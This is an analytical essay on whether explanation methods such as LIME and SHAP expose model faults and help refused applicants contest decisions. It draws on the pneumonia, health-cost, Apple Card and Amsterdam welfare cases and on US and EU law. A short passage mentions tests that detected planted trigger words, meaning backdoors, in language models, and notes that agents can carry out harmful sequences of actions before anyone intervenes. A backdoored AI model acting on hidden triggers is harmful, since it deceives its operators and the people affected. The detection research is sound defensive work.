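In experiments, researchers know what is wrong with a model because they planted the fault, but in practice somebody has to find it and then get the model repaired or withdrawn. There are well-documented cases from a hospital research project, a healthcare company, a bank and a city. None of the published accounts credits LIME or SHAP with the discovery, although an attribution could probably have exposed the fault in the hospital case.

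### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what the project found.

One method for predicting deaths from pneumonia produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent home asthma patients, who had been surviving because of intensive care.

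The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safer than they were. The researchers therefore kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial and went ahead only with readable models. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient.

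The people who saw the fault had the time and authority to respond, and did so before the networks could affect any patient. LIME and SHAP did not exist yet. If the researchers had been able to run SHAP on the networks, it would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk of patients who had it, and a doctor would have found that as strange as the rule. It is less clear whether SHAP would have helped them find faults they had no reason to suspect.

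For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. They fitted a generalized additive model, the readable kind that Kaur and colleagues tested, with a few extra terms for pairs of features. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate also revealed a quirk in the records, where the rate was zero for 91% of patients, apparently because hospitals had entered normal rates that way. The model therefore had no data on rates between 40 and 120.

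Someone who finds a fault in an additive model can edit the curve responsible. The model adds its curves together on the log-odds scale. Suppose a hospital admits everyone whose risk of death is above 8%, and a patient's risk is 10% before the model takes her asthma into account. If the asthma term is −0.5, her risk falls to 6.3% and the hospital sends her home. Setting the term to zero leaves her risk at 10%, and setting it to +0.5 raises it to 15.5%, so the hospital admits her in either case. A doctor has to choose the new value, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment. SHAP might reveal the wrong sign in a neural network, but the network has no single number that someone could change to correct it.

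Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how people use the model. Caruana's lecture slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), call the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under normal care. It needs repair before doctors use it to choose that care. An explanation of the model would be the same for both uses.

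### The healthcare algorithm that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a fault by comparing a model's scores with patients' health, rather than by reading the model as the pneumonia project had. They studied a commercial algorithm that, like ImpactPro, predicted patients' costs so that health systems could select who received extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, because unequal access to care had kept their costs down. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

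An accurate attribution would have shown this algorithm working as designed. Suppose a hypothetical version predicts a patient's cost next year as 2,000 plus 0.75 times last year's cost. Two patients each have four chronic conditions, but one sees doctors regularly and cost 12,000 last year, while the other struggles to get appointments and cost 4,000. The model predicts 11,000 for the first and 5,000 for the second, so a programme that accepts patients with predicted costs above 10,000 takes only the first.

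SHAP would attribute +3,000 to the first patient's past costs and −3,000 to the second's. Both figures are exactly right, and the predictions may be right too. A readable model would not solve the problem either, since anyone can read this formula. Someone can find the fault only by comparing patients with similar scores on information from outside the model, such as the number of chronic conditions.

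A doctor who saw that low past costs were the main reason for a low score might still ask whether the patient had trouble getting care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment, and that data scientists and compliance teams may also have lacked the knowledge to catch the problem. This is plausible, but it is not a finding about the people involved. It would have been simpler to ask about the target, meaning what the model would predict, before building the model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes that question in its first stage, which covers model definition and design.

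Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the fault but could not change the product. They took their results to the manufacturer, which, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. This matters because the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The new target could help future patients once health systems adopted it, but it came too late for those the old version had already passed over.

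### Apple Card and the explanations customers did not get

The alleged harm in the Apple Card case was sex discrimination. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's customer service could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Banking Dive quotes the entrepreneur accusing Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, of handing credit decisions to "a black box".

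The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card and found no unlawful discrimination. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants, in which women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained. The bank identified the factors in every case, such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments, and all were lawful. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

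Explanations were possible, but the customers who wanted them did not get them. US law requires lenders to explain refusals, but not low credit limits. The investigation did not find discrimination, but the regulator concluded that more transparency could have reduced the confusion. Transparency might also have prevented some of the distrust.

Publicity changed outcomes faster than any explanation did. Within days of the complaints, long before the regulator reported, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing. Less prominent customers could then appeal sooner too, but they could not count on the same attention to their limits.

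Cickovic and Serafino use Apple Card as an example of what attribution methods struggle to explain. They say that women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. The regulator's analysis contradicts this, so the case is poor evidence against attribution methods.

Despite this finding, average limits for women and men could still have differed. Suppose a bank offers 10,000 to everyone with a long credit history and 2,000 to everyone else, and half of men but only a third of women have a long history. Men's average limit is then 6,000 and women's is about 4,667. A regression that controls for credit history would show no effect of sex, and SHAP would correctly attribute the low limits to short histories. The regulator warns that lawful factors such as credit history can carry past discrimination into present decisions. Even with more faithful explanations, lawmakers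 would still have to decide whether lenders should be allowed to use such factors.

### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam started with many of the precautions that critics recommend. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding more of the applications that warranted investigation. Its model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of readable additive model used for pneumonia in Caruana's slides. It used 15 features, none of which recorded gender or ethnicity, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants and visit their homes, but a flag did not mean refusal.

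The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists further safeguards. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Staff received training and instructions on not trusting the model too much.

The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and documentation and designed tests that the city ran on its own data. For the original model, four measures of fairness gave these results:

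| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

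The measures are linked, since

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that were wrong

If the city had still flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants but cut the share wrongly flagged to 13.70%, 25.8% of those flags would have been wrong. The gap with Dutch applicants on the second measure would have grown from 6.3 to 13.8 percentage points. Lighthouse overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The city could instead have flagged only 41.1% of non-Dutch applicants, with a third of those flags still wrong. That would have equalised the third measure, narrowed the gaps on the first and fourth, and left the second unchanged, although the model would have missed more applications that warranted investigation. But if the groups differ in how many applications warrant investigation, they cannot match on all four measures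 unless the model never wrongly flags anyone.

Before using the model on residents, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones. This had no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones. The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others.

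Suppose 40 of 100 past cases with Western nationalities carry the label "investigation-worthy", and 60 of 100 with non-Western nationalities do. Giving the 40 a weight of 1.25 and the 60 a weight of about 0.83 makes each group of labelled cases count as 50. The cases without the label get the reverse weights, about 0.83 for the 60 Western cases and 1.25 for the 40 non-Western ones, so they also count as 50 in each group. A feature that only stands in for nationality then no longer helps the model predict the label.

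When the city tested the reweighted model, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western nationalities had almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. In 2023, the city went ahead with a pilot of about three months, in which the model screened every incoming application. The bias had reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding an application that warranted one hardly changed. In late November, the city announced it was shelving the project.

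Being able to read the model did not prevent this. A caseworker could see which details had raised an applicant's score and could stop an individual investigation. But someone had to count the results for the whole pilot to discover that women were wrongly flagged more often. Lighthouse suggests that the cut-off was too low, partly because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while the city's old process flagged only about 7% of recipients. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

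The people running the project had the authority to stop it and did. Some residents had already been through needless investigations by then, so the testing limited the harm but did not prevent all of it. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

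The Pulitzer Center's copy of the investigation quotes a critic of Smart Check who saw "unfixable problems" in using the algorithm on real people. He objected to any use of the system, so better testing, explanations or reweighting would not have been enough for him. The investigation also describes the pride of the consultant who managed the pilot and hoped to remove bias from the benefits system.

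### Changing the model instead of explaining it

Unlike an explanation, reweighting changes the scores. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, measured the effect of several such changes using 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. None of the models used sensitive attributes as inputs. The disparate impact ratio is the same measure as the adverse impact ratio, so a value below 0.80 fails the four-fifths test.

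| Model | AUC | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With reweighting | 1.1 points lower than before | 0.85 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing penalises a model during training if a second model can guess an applicant's group from the first model's output. If the lender approves 60 in every 100 applicants from the better-off group, it approves about 40 in every 100 from the other group at a ratio of 0.67, and 51 at a ratio of 0.85. The loss of 1.1 AUC points means that the model ranks about 11 more pairs in the wrong order out of every 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaults and one who repays.

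That looks like a good tradeoff, and it did not require explaining any individual decision. The lender had to know each applicant's group, compare the groups' results, and retrain the model.

Amsterdam's reweighted model also looked much fairer on past applications, but the improvement did not last through three months of real use. Alcarva's results come from past applications too, so a lender that adopted the method would have to keep measuring the ratio after release. A higher ratio also doesn't show whether the newly approved applicants can repay their loans, and lending to people who cannot would also harm them.

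### Readable models or explained ones

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. The pneumonia case is good evidence for her argument. Researchers found the asthma fault in a readable model, and found similar patterns in a later one without looking for them. The later model, an additive one, was about as accurate as the best opaque method that Caruana and colleagues ran alongside it. Its AUC was 0.858 compared with 0.849 on the pneumonia data, and 0.783 compared with 0.784 for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

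That second task also shows that a readable model can become too large to read in full. The data had 3,956 features and the model had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Reading such a list is much like reading SHAP values, except that the terms are exactly what the model adds up and an expert can edit them.

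Alcarva's lender would have lost more predictive performance by choosing a readable model, since logistic regression was 5.8 AUC points behind the neural network. Logistic regression is very simple, and a readable model that can fit curves might have closed some of the gap, as one did for pneumonia. But the logistic regression also failed the four-fifths test, so choosing it would have reduced the disparity without eliminating it.

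*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds to Rudin's claim that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful. It argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement.

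The first half of that reply is convincing, because Rudin's point applies to a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model. A statement such as "asthma lowers this patient's predicted risk" can be true while leaving out almost everything else about the model, and it would have been enough to alert a doctor. The comparison with human colleagues is weaker. It may justify a doctor using an imperfect explanation as one piece of evidence among several, but a validator deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model actually does.

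Hatherley and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations helped. In one, by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. In another, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. So the disappointing results with fraud analysts don't hold for every task. But a radiologist can check a highlighted spot for herself, much as people could check the highlighted route in the maze experiments.

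Hatherley and colleagues' defence is also more modest than its title may suggest. They accept that explanations may fail to reveal spurious correlations and can encourage over-reliance. They propose countermeasures, such as having doctors record their own judgement before seeing the system's advice, and they want hospitals to monitor systems closely after introducing them. This kind of monitoring exposed the problems in Amsterdam.

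The cases support Rudin's advice to try a readable model first. If it is about as accurate as an opaque one, an organisation can find and edit faults while losing little accuracy. The cases give less support to the idea that readability is enough. The cost-predicting algorithm would have been just as unfair with a readable formula, and Smart Check was readable from the start. Post-hoc explanations are still useful for inspecting an opaque model that an organisation has good reason to keep, provided someone also compares the model's results across groups.

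### What US regulators ask of banks

US banking regulators give explanation a similarly limited role. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the model risk guidance that had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter announcing the change, says the new version takes a more tailored, risk-based approach. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

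*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024), written under the old guidance, lists conceptual soundness, outcome analysis and ongoing monitoring as the main parts of validation. All three remain in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Explanations come under conceptual soundness, which concerns a model's design and assumptions. Where a bank can't easily evaluate the theory behind a model, "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. The guidance does not name LIME or SHAP or require any particular method.

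Outcome analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. If the errors exceed the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The comparison could show that a model overestimates how often people like the refused loan applicant default, which the attributions for her decision could not show. Banks would normally validate a model before first using it, but the guidance allows earlier use in urgent cases with extra controls, such as limits on the model's use. The guidance also covers vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

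The guidance calls for "effective challenge" by people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Sterz and colleagues require much the same of a person overseeing an AI system. A validator who has a SHAP chart but lacks that standing would not meet the requirement.

The guidance is weak protection for loan applicants, though. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are financial losses, misstated accounts and poor management decisions. A bank loses income when it wrongly refuses good customers, so it shares some of their interests. But a profitable model can still discriminate, and then applicants have to rely mainly on fair-lending law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards.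 Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

### Faults that never become public cases

Published cases probably understate how often explanations prevent harm. Engineers and data scientists appear to be the main users of explanations inside organisations, judging by the 2020 interview study that Brookings cites and the later interviews by Krishna and colleagues. If one of them notices that a loan model relies on a suspicious postcode flag and removes the flag before release, the company has little reason to publish the fix. The pneumonia fault is an exception because researchers wrote about it.

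The published cases are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out faults that no one has found. Some of those faults may be in models whose explanations looked reasonable. Rotterdam and France had no results to report from tests they didn't run. Even the Amsterdam figures depend on the city's cooperation, because it ran the analyses itself to protect applicants' data. It could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, although Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. Four cases can show that a certain kind of failure happens and how people discovered it, but not how common it is or what proportion of faults LIME and SHAP catch.

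### Language-model agents

The models in these cases produce one score at a time, while an agent built on a language model carries out a sequence of actions, such as searching records, editing a file and sending a letter. The sequence may cause harm even if each step looks reasonable. Suppose a lender's agent finds an old address, writes "lives in a flagged area" in the applicant's file, and two steps later drafts a refusal that relies on its own note. An attribution for the letter might correctly point to the note, but someone would have to trace the note back to the old address. In the 2025 and 2026 tests with planted trigger words, LIME and KernelSHAP often ranked the triggers highly, which gives some reason to think that attributions could help with a single step. Those tests covered only single outputs, so they don't show that attributions can explain a chain of actions or help anyone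 interrupt it in time. The new model-risk guidance for US banks doesn't cover such agents either, because it excludes generative and agentic AI, on which the OCC said the agencies planned to request information. A log of every action and a rule that a person must approve each refusal would address the sequence more directly, as long as that person had the time to check the address and the power to stop the letter.

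## Whether a refused person can use an explanation to overturn a decision

A person refused a loan has the strongest reason to look for a mistake, but she usually has only a letter. If the letter contains LIME weights or SHAP values, they describe the lender's model, and their calculation does not take into account whether she would have repaid.

The invented lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.50, and its model gives the applicant 0.60. Her SHAP values are the same whether that score is right or wrong:

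| True risk for people like her | Model's score | High debt | Flagged postcode | The refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.175 | wrong by the lender's own rule |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.175 | right by the lender's own rule |

A more faithful method would not help her tell these cases apart, because it would only describe the same model more accurately. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme example in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data, with 96% accuracy, and trained the same classifier again on random labels. In the example they show, the SHAP explanations of the two are hard to tell apart, although the second had learned nothing about cancer.

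### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben and colleagues, who distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, rank the grounds for contesting one from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision misjudges the person, who would have repaid | Relevant facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic | The decision misjudges what the person's features warrant | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
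| Somewhere contestable | The decision is wrong for someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an anchor, combined with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The score is wrong for someone with similar features | LIME, combined with a correct intuition |

Only the top two levels concern the applicant's own decision. Most models make mistakes about some people, so an error at the lower levels gives a lender little reason to reverse a particular refusal.

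If LIME shows that a higher income would have counted against an applicant, she has good reason to be suspicious. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her intuition is correct, she has found only that the model gives an inaccurate score to some case close to hers, which may not be her own. This limits what people can gain by combining an explanation with common sense, as supporters of explanation often suggest they do.

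For example, suppose another lender measures income on a scale from 0 to 1 and lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.50. An applicant's income is 0.30. For incomes near hers, the model estimates the chance of repaying as 0.60 minus income, so it gives her 0.30 and the lender refuses her. A version of LIME that works directly on income gives it a coefficient of −1. Here are two possibilities for the truth, both of which fit her belief that a higher income should help:

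| True chance of repaying | For the applicant | For someone with an income of 0.35 | Model's estimate for that person | The applicant's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to income | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | right |
| Income plus 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 | wrong |

The model is faulty in both cases, and she was right to find the explanation odd. But in the first case the lender should still refuse her and everyone whose income is within 0.1 of hers.

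The proof also requires LIME's surrogate to fit the model well, since otherwise the odd coefficient might come from the surrogate. If LIME draws incomes evenly from within 0.1 of the applicant's, the surrogate's typical error must be below about 0.058. People's intuitions can also be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues note that very high incomes may go with volatile self-employment, which could justify a lower score. They don't analyse standard SHAP, but they doubt that a counterfactual version could reliably show even that the model is inaccurate somewhere near the applicant, because it runs the model on cases far from the applicant.

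A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's features that would have led to a different decision, for example "you would have received the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher". Researchers usually look for the smallest such change. A refused applicant might object that she should get the same decision as someone so similar to her. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake could be approving the other person. Anchors, which explain decisions with rules, have a similar limitation.

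### Three kinds of evidence for a reversal

The first kind comes from equally good models that disagree. A lender can repeat its training with a different random starting point, or with other choices that its data don't settle, and get models that are about equally accurate overall but differ on particular people. Suppose it trains 100 models this way, and 70 would refuse the applicant while 30 would lend to her. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong about her, so provided her data are correct, a model drawn at random from this process has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this disagreement to applicants.

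This figure may show that a refusal depended on an arbitrary choice, but it can't show that the refusal is probably wrong, because it can never exceed 50%. The method also misses faults that all the models share. If the lender cares about unpaid loans but trains every model to predict late payments, all 100 may agree on the wrong answer.

Wrong data can be much stronger evidence. If the applicant proves that she has moved out of the flagged postcode, her correct score is 0.20 and she should get the loan. This assumes that the model handles correct data properly, which a lender that uses it can hardly deny. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that applicants should be able to see the data about them and try a limited number of alternative values in the model.

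The third kind is evidence that the model never considered. Suppose 100 applicants have high debt and a flagged postcode, and 60 of them will default. The model's score of 0.60 is right, and the lender refuses all of them. But 40 of the applicants have a relative who has guaranteed the loan, and only 10 of those 40 will default, compared with 50 of the other 60. If the lender considered guarantees, it would lend to the 40 and refuse the rest. It would then make 20 mistakes, 10 loans that go unpaid and 10 refusals of people who would have repaid, instead of the 40 it makes by refusing everyone.

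Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, using more evidence never increases the number of wrong decisions, as long as the predictions are the best possible given that evidence. But the lender may have no data on how guarantees affect repayment. The applicant then has to persuade someone that her guarantee matters, and she can't use LIME or SHAP to find out about a fact that the model never received.

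### What an explanation can still point to

An explanation can help a refused person seek a review even when it isn't enough to overturn the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes information that should trigger a review from information that should reverse the result. If the refused applicant's address is out of date, the postcode in her explanation may prompt her to ask for a review, and the correct address then justifies the reversal. Helping applicants spot such errors is probably the best argument for giving them LIME or SHAP explanations.

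However, the explanation might not mention the fact that the lender got wrong. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. If the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, she could work out that hers already was. But the bank might give her a different counterfactual that is equally true. The invented lender could likewise tell its applicant that she would have got the loan with less debt, and she might spend a year paying off debt when correcting her address would have been enough.

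A full SHAP list would at least include the postcode, but unless the letter also states which address the lender holds, she might assume the list means her new postcode. To fix such errors, Huang and Grote propose that the bank show people their records and ask them to confirm the details, which doesn't require an explanation method.

Explanations can also help someone find relevant evidence that the model did not use. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. The explanation shows him which assumption to challenge, but to use it he has to know how diet, iron and his condition are related, or get help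 from someone who does.

For someone who suspects discrimination, the most useful counterfactual may be that she would have been accepted if she belonged to another group. This is useless as advice, because she can't change her group, but it may be strong grounds for a complaint. Finding it can require changing several characteristics at once. A hiring model might accept white men but reject white women, Black men and Black women, so a Black woman would still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were changed. With two yes/no characteristics there are three combinations of changes to check, and with five there are 31. This method would also find no discrimination by the invented lender, because its formula contains the postcode and not the group label.

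Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to put several questions of their own to the model, helped by a case worker who understands the law and the statistics. The number of questions would have to be limited, because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. The proposal would address many of the problems they identify, but it would cost more than sending an automatic explanation, and they leave open what cost would be acceptable.

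### When the lender chooses the explanation

Aisha might miss the useful counterfactual by accident, but a lender could also withhold it deliberately. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the giver and receiver of the explanation have opposing interests. A bank that expects a legal challenge has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest.

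It has plenty of choice without falsifying anything. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the background data and, within limits, the model itself. Bordt and colleagues tested how much these choices matter:

- On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- For a typical person in the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.
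- On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but could have quite different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom they agreed.

The invented lender could reduce the postcode's SHAP value from 0.175 to zero by using only customers from flagged areas as background data. A judge might find that choice unreasonable, but could not show that the lender had miscalculated the value. Bordt and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct explanation, so outsiders will struggle to prove that a bank chose a misleading one.

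They also argue that an independent examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice about explanations the bank supplies, but an examiner could still run SHAP herself, since the bank would then not control the choices that shape the explanation.

The interests of a lender and an applicant sometimes align. If an old address caused the refusal, both gain from correcting it, because the lender wants customers who will repay. Their interests conflict more when the applicant alleges discrimination, because if the lender admits it in one case, thousands of other claims could follow.

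Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that methods such as LIME are a poor basis for a legal requirement even when nobody manipulates them, because the reasons they give are not unique, are not sincere and come after the fact. In their example, a fictional law school uses a neural network to select students by admission test scores and college grades, and explains the network with a straight-line approximation. A student with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. If she relied on the explanation and applied again with 3.2, the school would reject her again.

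That line fits the network well for average students but badly for her. LIME would normally fit a separate line near each student, which should reduce the error. Babic and Cohen reply that explanations are insincere if they differ from person to person. This is their weakest argument, because a model can treat the same feature differently for different people. In the loan formula, removing the postcode flag lowers the score by 0.40 for someone with high debt and by 0.20 for someone without high debt, so two applicants could receive different figures that are both true.

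Babic and Cohen would rather have organisations openly weigh the drawbacks of using a readable model. In their invented data on 150 students, a readable linear model makes nine mistakes and a neural network makes six, but the linear model wrongly rejects only one student, compared with the network's two. Rejected applicants might therefore prefer the linear model even though it is less accurate overall, and they could also check its arithmetic.

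### What the law gives a refused applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The regulation doesn't allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It also allows different ways of choosing the reasons, such as comparing her with applicants who scored at or just above the lender's minimum, or with all applicants. Two lenders could therefore follow the rules and give the same person different reasons, because they chose different comparison groups. This choice resembles the choice of background data in SHAP.

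The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal even if it uses a complex algorithm. This duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

Regulation B gives the applicant the reasons for the refusal but no right to have the lender review its decision. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute mistakes in it. The report may be more useful to her than the list of reasons if the lender used wrong data.

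Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Article 22 covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

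In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An agency therefore can't always avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to the lender.

It was less clear whether people could demand an explanation of their own result. Bordt and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the GDPR mentions such an explanation only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding introduction, and that the court would have to settle the question. It largely did so on 27 February 2025 in C-203/22, a case about a customer in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data.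 The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it has the same problem, because the company chooses which changes to mention.

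Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a claim to all three of their kinds of evidence. The right to express a view would let an applicant submit facts that the model ignored. Their case for access to the data and to information about disagreement between models relies on Recital 71, which calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. The argument for submitting new facts is the strongest because it rests on a binding article rather than a recital. A court might well reject a duty to train 100 models and report how many disagree.

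The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. Its Article 18(8) covers credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, express their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. This would help the refused loan applicant more than an explanation alone, because she could report the old address and have someone reconsider the refusal. The directive doesn't guarantee that the review will overturn it.

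Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems, a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't itself give them a right to have the decision reviewed, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, according to the National Law Review, an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for others. Article 86 is separate from those duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so applicants can't safely rely on it before December 2027.

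None of these European provisions requires LIME or SHAP, and legal researchers doubt that such methods would be enough. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal scholars technical explanations and asked whether these satisfied the GDPR, but could not establish that any of the methods complied. The scholars' judgements depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares several areas of European law and concludes that each needs explanations with different properties. It finds current methods especially lacking in faithfulness and in estimates of their own uncertainty.

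*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements. The ranking may help a company choose a method, but a high rank doesn't mean an applicant could use the explanation to correct a wrong refusal. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that explanation rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning work so differently. That criticism applies most directly to a right to an explanation alone. The Consumer Credit Directive also requires a review, which could correct an error such as a wrong address even if the explanation was poor.

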